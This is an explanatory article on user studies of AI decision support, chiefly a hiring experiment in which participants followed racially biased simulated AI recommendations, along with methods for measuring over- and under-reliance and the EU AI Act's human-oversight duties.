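# User studies of AI decision support in hiring and other high-stakes decisions

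## What these studies test, and why so many use hiring

User studies of AI decision support examine how people make decisions when software gives them a score, a ranking or a recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Doctors, judges, loan officers and recruiters all use such software. Engineers can measure how accurate it is on its own, but people may follow its advice always, sometimes or never. Their decisions are the ones that affect patients and job applicants, so researchers run experiments, surveys and interviews to see what people do with the advice. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews the design of over 100 such studies. Most concerned high-stakes fields such as justice, medicine and finance, where full automation often seems unsafe or unethical. Few tested the experts who work in those fields.

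### Five résumés and a recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a hiring experiment, put 528 people in the United States in the position of a recruiter. Each participant read a job description and the résumés of five men, saw which of them an AI system recommended, and had four minutes to pick three to interview. Two of the men had names and club memberships that suggested they were white. Two others had names and memberships that suggested they were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The researchers matched these four résumés for quality. Including a fifth, plainly unqualified man helped to hide the study's purpose and exposed participants who were not paying attention. Anyone who rejected him had to pick two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places.

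The researchers set the recommendations in advance instead of having an AI system produce them during the task. This method, known as simulated AI, let them control exactly how biased the advice was. Without advice, or with balanced advice, participants favoured white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice for a well-paid job recommended only white or only non-white candidates, participants chose a shortlist made up mostly of the recommended group about 90% of the time.

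### Changed, improved, or fair?

The experiment shows that advice can change decisions, but its design could not show whether advice improves them, because the four qualified candidates were equally good and no choice among them was a mistake. To measure improvement, researchers need ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. Lenders have one for the loans they make, because they see whether the borrower repays. Employers have much less to go on, since nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

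Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a procedure or decision to be, and researchers can only learn it by asking them. The Wilson experiment could not measure applicants' perceptions because its applicants were fictional. Real applicants might resent a tool that picks well, or be content with one that discriminates against them in ways they cannot see.

Evidence on one of these questions may not apply to another. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, describes an experiment in which Walter and two co-authors gave people a simple explanation of a biased algorithm. More participants could then identify the bias, which would have looked like a success if the researchers had only asked them about the algorithm. But their decisions were no better on average, because spotting bad advice and correcting it turned out to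 be separate skills.

### Reliance and the ways it goes wrong

Reliance is the degree to which a person's final decision follows the system's advice. People's opinions of the advice can be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In the Wilson experiment, participants who said the recommendations were of poor quality were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the advice backed only non-white candidates than when they had no advice.

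Over-reliance means following wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. Walter gives an example of each error from outside the laboratory. Police in the United States arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software misidentified him, and American judges overruled algorithmic recommendations so often that following them would have lowered incarceration considerably without reducing public safety. A warning that makes people suspicious of every recommendation will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so the overall rate of agreement with a system is a poor measure of how well people used it. Researchers therefore need to measure agreement with correct advice separately from agreement with wrong advice.

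Over-reliance is an outcome, and one possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation research of the 1990s, when psychologists worried that pilots with automated aids had stopped watching their other instruments. In a 1999 experiment that Walter cites, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task and distinguished two kinds of mistake: people missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong instructions even when other gauges contradicted the aid. In hiring, a recruiter would make the first kind of mistake by never opening the résumés that the software ranked low, and the second by interviewing a recommended applicant whose résumé plainly lacks the licence the job requires.

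Automation bias does not explain every case of over-reliance. A recruiter may read all the résumés carefully, be unable to choose between two good candidates, and follow the recommendation of a usually reliable tool. If the tool is wrong that time, the recruiter has over-relied on it without skipping any checks.

Forecasting experiments in the 2010s suggested the opposite. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well students would do in a degree programme or how US states would rank by number of departing airline passengers. Participants could tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it had done better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would improve the decision.

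These two bodies of work contradict each other less than they seem to, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, while Wilson's never learned whether any recommendation was right. The difficulty of the task probably matters too. Lai and colleagues point out that people may rely on AI more from the start when they find a task hard, so the results may not carry over to tasks where people outperform the AI. They suggest comparing tasks on four dimensions, including stakes and required expertise. Asking whether people in general trust algorithms too much or too little would therefore be a mistake.

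A third pattern, selective adherence, is following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes or prefers. It is harder to see in averages. A prejudiced recruiter might accept a recommendation to reject a Black applicant and overrule a recommendation to interview him. The recruiter's overall agreement with the software could look moderate, even though nearly all the disagreements hurt the same people. To detect the pattern, researchers have to vary the direction of the advice. Wilson and colleagues showed some participants advice that matched common American stereotypes about race and high-status work, and showed others advice that contradicted those stereotypes. Participants followed both kinds to roughly the same degree. This is evidence against selective adherence, but only in this one task and among participants who had shown no clear racial preference when they chose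 without advice.

### Why hiring suits the laboratory

Hiring became a popular setting only recently. In 2021, Lai and colleagues found relatively little research on AI assistance in human resources, despite public debate about its harms, and attributed this to a lack of datasets. Many researchers studied the prediction of reoffending instead, because they could download real defendants' records. Employers publish nothing comparable. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, the Wilson experiment's senior author, calls access to real hiring data "almost impossible" because of privacy and sensitivity.

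Researchers can get around the problem by writing the applicants themselves, which language models have made easy. Wilson and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o produce eight work histories for each of 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. They asked 40 people to score how well each history fitted the job, kept the four with the closest scores for each occupation, and added names and memberships. They could then change a candidate's apparent race by changing the name, say from Jamal Washington to Gary O'Brien, and the student association, while keeping the work history the same. Researchers can't edit a chest X-ray or a criminal record as freely and still have a believable case.

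Participants are also cheap, because the task needs no training. Most adults have some idea what an employer might look for in a résumé. Lay participants reading a cancer scan would be guessing, and researchers would learn little about radiologists from their answers. Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and paid each $8.65 for about 25 minutes. The total, roughly $5,000, would buy very little of doctors' or judges' time.

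Hiring also offers a clear way to measure discrimination. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks from employers than résumés with Black-sounding names. Experiments with AI advice use similar reasoning. If two candidates are equally qualified and decision-makers consistently prefer one race, the preference is evidence of discrimination. Researchers can therefore test for bias without a record of who would have performed better in the job, but the lack of such a record remains a problem for other questions. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), an earlier experiment, notes that employers discriminated in hiring long before automated systems revived interest in the subject.

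Finally, hiring decisions have real stakes. In 2018 the press reported that an internal Amazon hiring tool had discriminated against women. Wilson and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey by the website Resume Builder, in which only 21% of companies said they reject applicants without human review. The companies were describing their own practices, and a "review" could mean a careful reading or one click, but the survey suggests that a person usually works with the software. Participants in an online experiment, however, face almost none of the stakes of real hiring, because nobody loses a job offer when they choose carelessly and no manager asks for their reasons.

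### Most people have been applicants, and few have been recruiters

Hiring is a convenient setting because it is familiar, but its main weakness is that most participants learned what they know about it as applicants. Almost everyone has applied for a job, but far fewer people have filled one, and fewer still hire for a living.

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), based on interviews with 22 American recruiting professionals, divides recruitment into five stages. Someone designs the job and sets its requirements. Recruiters then advertise it or approach likely candidates, screen the applications, interview, and help a hiring manager decide on an offer. Applicants see the advertisement, the interview and perhaps the offer, but not the debate over the job's requirements or how their application was screened. In the five-résumé task, participants do only the screening, with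 the earlier stages already settled.

The Wilson experiment offers some evidence that participants' hiring experience may not affect the results. The researchers asked participants how much experience they had of hiring or managing employees. The most common answer, from 39.2% of them, was "a small amount", and adding experience to the statistical model of their choices did not significantly improve it. But this was an exploratory analysis, and the question had only three possible answers, so it could not distinguish someone who once helped to choose a colleague from someone who screens applications every week. Surati and colleagues note that the experiment included no human resources professionals, while several of their own interviewees had worked in recruiting for 15 years or more. Recruiters may have learned which of their past choices worked out, but they may also have picked up habits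 that make them quicker to accept a ranking, and researchers cannot tell which effect is larger from an experiment with lay people.

The objection mostly does not apply to studies of perceived fairness. Hiring procedures affect applicants, so ordinary job-seekers are the right people to ask whether a procedure treats applicants fairly.

### Human review as a legal safeguard

These experiments have a practical use under European law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for recruiting and selecting people as "high-risk", which places special duties on those who make and use it. Keeping a person in charge of the decision does not exempt the software. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who are free to override it. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision.

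One of the duties is human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output. The system must also enable them to remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on it. The article calls this tendency automation bias, a term from 1990s cockpit research.

These duties will not apply to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, delayed them. One reason, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026), was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. Tools already on the market by December 2027 come under the rules only if their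 design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring tool for years without these duties.

Lawmakers have several reasons for wanting a person involved. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds three in the literature that bear on fairness: a person can correct the system's errors and biases, can answer for the decision in a way software cannot, and can bring empathy to an unusual case. It also notes the standard objections to the first reason, that reviewers may over-rely on the system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. Accountability could justify human review even if reviewers caught no errors or biases, but researchers can test the claim that reviewers correct them.

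Walter wanted the law to require such tests for every high-risk use. The simplest would compare outcomes under human oversight with those the software would have produced alone. The Wilson experiment allows a rough version of this comparison. The researchers modelled its moderately biased advice on the measured behaviour of three real language models. For high-status jobs, this advice favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and the participants' shortlists did so 75% of the time. When the advice always favoured white candidates, the shortlists did so 90% of the time. The University of Washington presents this ten-point gap as a sign that people may have partly recognised the bias, but careless choices would also produce a gap. On these figures, lay reviewers with four minutes per decision removed none of the moderate bias and ten percentage points of the extreme bias.

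## How an experiment on reliance is designed and scored

Participants in the résumé experiment did not choose among the same candidates before they saw the advice, so the researchers could not tell which individual choices the advice had changed. Design decisions like this determine which questions a study can answer. Two experiments can also reach opposite conclusions about reliance simply because the researchers counted different things.

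### Participants, and the source of the advice

Few participants are professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that scored people's decisions for appropriate reliance. Twenty used novices, mostly crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. The average study had about 309 participants. Researchers can recruit that many people online within days, and they need large samples to detect small effects, such as a drop of a few percentage points in over-reliance after a warning. Professionals are much harder to recruit, although Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran a hiring experiment with recruiters.

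Raees and Papangelis note that people without expertise rely on AI more, especially when the task is complex, so an experiment with lay people may overstate how much experts would follow the same system. In about 45% of the studies they reviewed, the task did not match what participants knew.

Researchers also have to decide whether to use a real model or a simulated one. Seven of the 22 studies used simulated AI, which let the researchers set the accuracy, choose the kinds of error and show everyone the same mistakes. If a real model is right 95% of the time, someone who judges 20 cases will see one error on average, which is far too few to learn how that person handles wrong advice. But a real model's errors often have a pattern that an experienced user could learn to spot, and a researcher who invents errors has to guess at that pattern. Lai and colleagues warn that realistic simulation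 is difficult because models behave in complex ways. Simulated AI is therefore good for studying how people respond to a given kind of error, but not for estimating how many errors they would miss in an actual product.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

The simplest procedure is to show participants the case and the advice together. In the two-step procedure, participants judge the case without advice, then see the advice and give a final answer. Of the 22 studies, 20 used the two-step procedure and 4 used the simpler one; some used both.

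Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain why it helps to record a person's first judgement before showing them the AI's advice. Suppose a recruiter and an AI system both rate an applicant as suitable, and both are wrong. If the recruiter saw the advice from the start, researchers know only that the final answer matched wrong advice. They will probably record over-reliance, even though the recruiter might have made the same mistake alone. A first judgement lets researchers distinguish a person whom the advice misled from one whose own mistake it confirmed. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference also matters ethically.

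However, asking for a first judgement may change the behaviour being studied. Participants have to think about the case before they see the advice, and may then feel committed to their answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, and others saw it only after making their own. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy, although a later reanalysis (below) found differences in how the two groups used the advice. Recruiters who open a list already sorted by score don't make a first judgement, so the results of a two-step experiment may not apply to them.

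### A group without AI, and errors on purpose

To learn whether advice improves decisions, researchers need to know how well people decide without it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The 18 participants without AI were right 46% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and those who received recommendations were right 72% of the time. The advice helped a great deal, but mainly because the task was too hard for these participants. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so people with advice did slightly worse than the AI alone. Researchers need all three scores to test for complementarity, which means that people with advice do better than both people without it and the AI alone.

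In a two-step study, the first judgements can stand in for a group without AI, though imperfectly, because participants who know that help is coming may not try as hard.

Buçinca and colleagues also planted errors at six fixed points in a series of 24 questions, so that everyone met the first error at question 4 and the last at question 23. This gave them enough wrong advice to score, and it stopped some participants from losing confidence earlier than others because they happened to see an error sooner. It also made the AI wrong a quarter of the time, which regularly reminded people to check. A tool that errs once in 200 cases gives hardly any reminders, so people may check it much less, but experiments with frequent planted errors can't show whether they would.

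### Finding right answers

Every measure of over-reliance requires ground truth, and its source affects what the scores mean. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks whose ground truth comes from events in the world, such as whether a borrower repaid, from tasks whose ground truth comes from human labels, such as whether a photograph contains a horse. People are already good at labelling horses and gain little from AI help, but they are often bad at predicting events. For example, people asked to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones performed close to chance.

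Hiring has elements of both. Researchers could use past hires and check who passed a probation period, but the sample would then leave out everyone the employer rejected. They could ask experienced recruiters to agree on the best candidate, but "accuracy" would then mean agreement with other recruiters, including any prejudice they share. Or they could write the applications so that one candidate plainly lacks a required qualification, which gives a clear right answer but only in cases that are easier than most real ones. The standard measures also assume a single correct answer that people accept or reject. Raees and Papangelis point out that much generative AI output does not fit this assumption. For instance, an AI-written summary of an applicant's strengths can be partly right.

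### Pay, time limits and attention

Crowd workers earn the same fee for careless choices as for careful ones unless researchers pay for accuracy. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed crowd workers' pay in 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions, using a search that ended in November 2023. They found base pay in 83 papers, a bonus in 52 and both in 47. Eight papers contained no information about incentives.

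The bonus schemes varied a lot. In one study, participants earned $1 for taking part and another $5 if they got more than 65% of the answers right. In another, they gained five cents for a correct final prediction and lost two cents for a wrong one. With a threshold, participants who are sure to pass or have no hope of passing have no reason to try harder, while a payment for each answer gives them a reason to try on every case. Researchers usually don't explain how they chose the amounts.

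Thirty-six of the papers stated a purpose for their incentives, usually to make the experiment more like real life, but only 12 discussed what effect the incentives might have had. A few studies varied the pay to test this. In one, rewards affected over-reliance. In another, the amount at stake made no difference to how much lay people trusted a model, at least within the small range tested. Kaur and colleagues stress that these studies differed in their tasks and measures, so the results don't necessarily conflict. It remains uncertain whether a few dollars can reproduce the pressures of a real job. Participants also have to understand a pay scheme and believe in it. Only five papers covered how researchers explained the pay to participants, and in one of those studies the researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half and then paid it to everyone.

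Paying participants for accuracy does not always reward careful thought, because a participant who is worse at the task than the AI may earn the largest bonus by copying its every answer. Researchers also need ground truth to pay for accuracy, so the résumé experiment could not have used this scheme.

A time limit makes conditions more equal across participants and can imitate a heavy workload. But Lai and colleagues list time constraints among the reasons other than trust that people follow a system, so participants who accept a recommendation with seconds left may not trust it. Crowd workers on a flat fee face time pressure even without a limit, because they earn more per hour by finishing early.

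Attention checks are meant to catch people who click without reading, because random clicking would look like a mixture of over-reliance and under-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues asked questions such as "What color is the sky?" and excluded 17 of 200 people from one experiment and 11 of 113 from another. A question that easy catches only the most careless people, but a harder check might also remove the behaviour researchers set out to study, because lapses of attention are part of automation bias.

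### What participants know about the system

Participants can't judge how much to rely on a system if they know nothing about its record. Researchers may state its accuracy, offer practice rounds, or show after each case whether the advice was right. Each can change reliance, as Dietvorst's forecasting experiments showed for feedback on mistakes.

Stated accuracy can also mislead participants, because it usually comes from test data and, as Lai and colleagues note, a system may perform differently on the cases people encounter. Researchers who use simulated AI can make its stated accuracy match its accuracy on those cases. If researchers say nothing about accuracy and give no feedback, participants may rely on the AI too much or too little because they misjudged its quality, which is a different failing from knowing its quality and using its advice badly.

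### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the simplest measure of reliance:

Agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

It needs neither ground truth nor a first judgement, but it counts every case in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. The switch rate avoids this by counting only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first judgement:

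Switch rate = decisions changed to match the advice ÷ cases in which the first judgement differed from the advice

Eight of the 22 studies reported each of these. When the answer is a number, such as a suitability score, researchers can use weight of advice, which measures how far the person moved:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A recruiter who first gives an applicant 60, sees the AI's score of 80 and settles on 70 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Zero means the recruiter ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. The weight can't be calculated if the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero. Averages are also ambiguous, since an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the participants adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

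None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed scoring people on two rates, both based only on cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ. For yes-or-no questions, the definitions are:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first judgements that met right advice

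Relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first judgements that met wrong advice

A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and a person who always ignores it scores the reverse. Someone who could reliably tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI agreed with the person's first judgement, because nobody can observe whether they relied on the AI or on themselves.

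The same change can raise one rate and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples accepted more good corrections than people who saw explanations based on the features of the case. They also kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. Because the comparison groups differ, the two results can't be combined into a net gain or loss, but reporting only the first rate would have made the examples look purely helpful.

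A combined score can mislead in a similar way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance as a single percentage, which rose by 2.1 or 3.8 points when explanations were added, depending on how the advice was presented. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more willing to follow any advice, right or wrong. If most of the advice is right, that raises the combined score even if nobody has become better at spotting errors.

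### A hundred cases

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a recruiter looks at the applications of 100 past hires and judges whether each person passed probation. The recruiter then sees an AI system's answer and may change their own. Initially, both are right on 60 cases, only the AI on 20, only the recruiter on 10, and neither on 10. Alone, the recruiter would get 70 right and the AI 80. They disagree on the 30 cases where only one of them is right.

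The recruiter could ignore the AI, always follow it, or decide case by case. Suppose the recruiter decides case by case, accepts 10 of the 20 good corrections, keeps 8 of the 10 correct first judgements, and never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

| | Ignores the AI | Always follows | Decides case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 70 | 80 | 78 |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 100% | 82% |
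| Switch rate | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The agreement rate is 70% even for the recruiter who ignores the AI. The recruiter who decides case by case looks the most discerning on the two rates, yet gets fewer answers right than one who copies the AI every time. The two rates get equal prominence, but they cover groups of different sizes. Following the AI could gain a correct answer in 20 cases and lose one in only 10. The case-by-case recruiter missed ten of those gains and avoided eight of the losses, ending with two fewer correct answers than the recruiter who copied the AI.

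The example also shows why published figures for over-reliance are hard to compare. The case-by-case recruiter's final decision matched the AI's advice in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, or 60%. But in ten of those 12, the recruiter had already made the same mistake alone. Researchers who count only correct first judgements that the advice overturned would report 2 out of 10, or 20%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides those two cases by all 30 disagreements, or about 7%. All three measures are defensible, and readers can't tell from the term "over-reliance rate" alone which one the researchers used.

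### The best score a rational person could reach

The case-by-case recruiter gave 22 wrong answers, of which 12 matched wrong advice and 10 came from rejecting right advice. This recruiter would have scored higher by following the AI every time, even though the split in errors suggests too much reliance on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identify this kind of contradiction in the research in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet researchers who mark each decision find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice.

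Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. This rational agent sees the case, the person's first judgement and the AI's advice, and picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected score. Guo and colleagues define three reference points:

- The baseline is the best score available without looking at individual cases, by always choosing the AI or always choosing the person. In the example it is 80.
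- The benchmark is the rational agent's expected score.
- The value of combining the two is the benchmark minus the baseline.

In the example, the benchmark can't exceed 90, because both answers are wrong in ten cases. It would reach 90 only if the applications contained enough information to tell who was right in every disagreement. Suppose instead that 18 of the 30 disagreements concern applicants with conventional careers, where the AI is right 16 times, and 12 concern career changers, where the recruiter is right 8 times. If the applications offer no other way to tell who is right, a rational agent would follow the AI on conventional careers and the recruiter on career changers, and would score 60 + 16 + 8 = 84. If they offered no way to tell at all, the best policy would be to always follow the AI, for a score of 80, and no training or warning could produce complementarity.

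Guo and colleagues say people over-rely only if they side with the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the rational agent would, whereas under the usual definition, following wrong advice is always over-reliance. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), had already observed that explanations seldom led people to agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice. No one can meet that standard if the available information can't identify the wrong advice.

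Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, they calculate what a rational agent would score if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. In the example, reaching the ceiling of 90 requires following the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, but the case-by-case recruiter followed it in 12. A rational agent limited to 12 would choose cases where the AI was right and score 60 + 12 + 10 = 82. The recruiter therefore lost eight points by following the AI too seldom and another four by choosing the wrong cases. The recruiter who always followed the AI lost ten points, all from following it too often.

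Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way. In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational agent would have gained almost nothing from their judgement. Complementarity was therefore unlikely to appear, and its absence was weak evidence about people's ability to work with AI. In a 2021 experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, Gagan Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy more closely to people's. They found that explanations brought no improvement and suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more, so telling them to trust it less would not have helped much.

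The third was the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. Participants who made their own judgement before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the advice immediately. Judging first seems to have brought people closer to the right overall level of reliance without helping them recognise which predictions to accept.

To use this method, researchers need ground truth and, ideally, a first judgement. When the cases are complex, they also have to estimate what a rational agent could have learned from them. If each case is unique, an agent fitted to the results can look perfect because it has in effect memorised the answers. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper estimate this way, so they checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. The framework also covers only choices between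 two answers, so it does not apply when a recruiter settles on a score halfway between their own and the AI's.

### Proxy tasks and stated trust

Around 2020, many researchers used a proxy task, in which participants predicted what the AI would decide, or asked participants how much they trusted the system, instead of scoring real decisions. The meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues tested whether these methods led to the same conclusions as scoring real decisions.

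Both experiments compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's answer. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received recommendations with explanations. Each participant who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

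| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct predictions when the AI's explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Real decisions: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decisions: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Scores on the proxy task did not predict that one kind of explanation would help people catch more of the AI's errors, but in real decisions the gap was 15 percentage points. Trust was also a poor guide, because people making real decisions trusted the ingredient lists more but did worse with them when the AI was wrong. Participants in the proxy task preferred the explanations that later worked better and also trusted them more, which was the reverse of the trust result in real decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanations, whereas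 people making a decision can skim them. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

In a smaller study, eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as participants in the proxy task had. Talking through each case probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Thinking aloud may therefore change the way people decide, which is what researchers use the method to study.

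The experiments had weaknesses. Participants did not give a judgement before seeing the advice, so some who answered wrongly after wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. The questions were also about food, with trivial stakes. Still, researchers have largely accepted the main lesson. All 22 studies in the 2026 review scored behaviour, though 20 also collected opinions.

In a later study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. The meal experiment is consistent with this. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer after wrong advice matches the AI's, so participants agreed with more of the errors when they had the explanations they trusted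 more. Stated trust may give a rough idea of how often people will follow a system, but it is a poor guide to whether they will follow it at the right times. In the 2026 study, people who made more use of the underlying evidence also reported relying on the AI less, so a low trust score can come from careful checking as well as from algorithm aversion.

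## Online hiring experiments with lay participants

Most online hiring experiments with lay people measure discrimination rather than accuracy. Researchers give participants candidates with matched qualifications, change what the software shows about them, and see whether choices shift between races or genders. This design limits what the experiments can show about reliance on the software.

### Six kinds of advice

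In the résumé experiment, Wilson and colleagues gave each participant four rounds of screening, either all for high-status jobs (paying about $110,000 to $135,000 a year) or all for low-status jobs ($30,000 to $35,000). Participants had no advice in the first round. In the other three, they received balanced, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. Balanced advice recommended one white and one non-white man, while severely biased advice recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. Since the bias could favour either group, there were six conditions.

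The researchers based the moderate level of bias on three language models that rank documents by their similarity to a query. Each model ranked résumés against job descriptions, and the researchers counted how many résumés in the top 10% belonged to each race. For high-status jobs, the models favoured white men over Black men 84% of the time, over Asian men 77% and over Hispanic men 61%. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had used the same method in an earlier audit, summarised in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. It found that men's names did better than women's in 51.9% of tests and worse in 11.1%. Racial gaps were larger, so the later experiment varied race and used only men. Racial disparities in deployed tools may be larger or smaller than in these three models. The researchers created the opposite moderate condition by swapping the groups, which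 produced a bias the models did not have.

The table shows the estimated share of shortlists on which white men held two of the three places.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white men | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours non-white men | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only white men | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only non-white men | 9% | 14% |

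The pattern was similar whether the non-white candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic.

The 90% figure is easy to misread because even participants who followed severely biased advice completely gave one place to the other group. The advice recommended two men, but participants had to pick three. Without advice, each of the four qualified men had about a 75% chance of getting an interview. When the software recommended only white men for a high-status job, each white man's chance rose to about 95% and each non-white man's fell to about 55%, a large penalty for his name but much less than total exclusion.

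For low-status jobs, white men held the majority on 41% of shortlists without advice and 54% with balanced advice, but this 12-point gap was not statistically significant. The experiment could therefore also have missed a modest racial preference among people choosing alone, so it is safer to say that the researchers detected no discrimination without AI than that there was none. Participants could also see each non-white man's race in the name of a student association, which may have made them more careful to look fair. The effects of severe bias are much clearer, because they were two to four times as large as the 12-point gap.

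### A third of the trials removed

The 575 participants completed 2,300 trials, of which the researchers analyzed 1,526. They removed 345 because the participant had picked the unqualified fifth man, and another 429 because the software had recommended candidates at the wrong rates in the balanced and moderate rounds of the experiment's first wave. They kept that wave's other rounds, where the answers did not differ significantly from those of later waves.

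The 345 trials give a rough idea of how much careless clicking remained. Someone who picks three of five candidates at random will include the unqualified man 60% of the time. If random clicking explained all 345 trials, another 230 random trials would have passed the check, or about 12% of those left at that stage. Random shortlists favour each group equally often, so they would account for about six of the ten points by which shortlists fell short of the severe advice. Some participants probably picked the man on purpose, which would make the true number of random trials lower, but carelessness could still explain much of the shortfall.

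Participants also had little chance to spot a pattern, because each saw one round of moderate bias and one of severe bias. A recruiter who used the same tool for months would see many more recommendations and might notice the bias or get used to it.

### Who followed the advice

Wilson and colleagues also looked for traits that made people more or less likely to follow biased advice. Hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring, and stated beliefs about race and status were not retained in their statistical model. A European Commission experiment tested professionals directly.

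Participants' opinions of the advice mattered, but in an odd way. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe advice matched racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. The researchers suggest this is because stereotypical bias is easier to recognise. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the advice after making their choices, so some may have called it unimportant because they had not followed it.

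Some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards. In this test, which takes about five minutes, people sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and their speed is meant to reveal automatic associations, in this case between race and social status. Among those who took it first, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs was about 13% higher. In the comparison of white and Asian men, the main change was a 12.6% fall in preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs. The University of Washington summarised these results as a 13% drop in bias and suggested that employers might include such tests in training.

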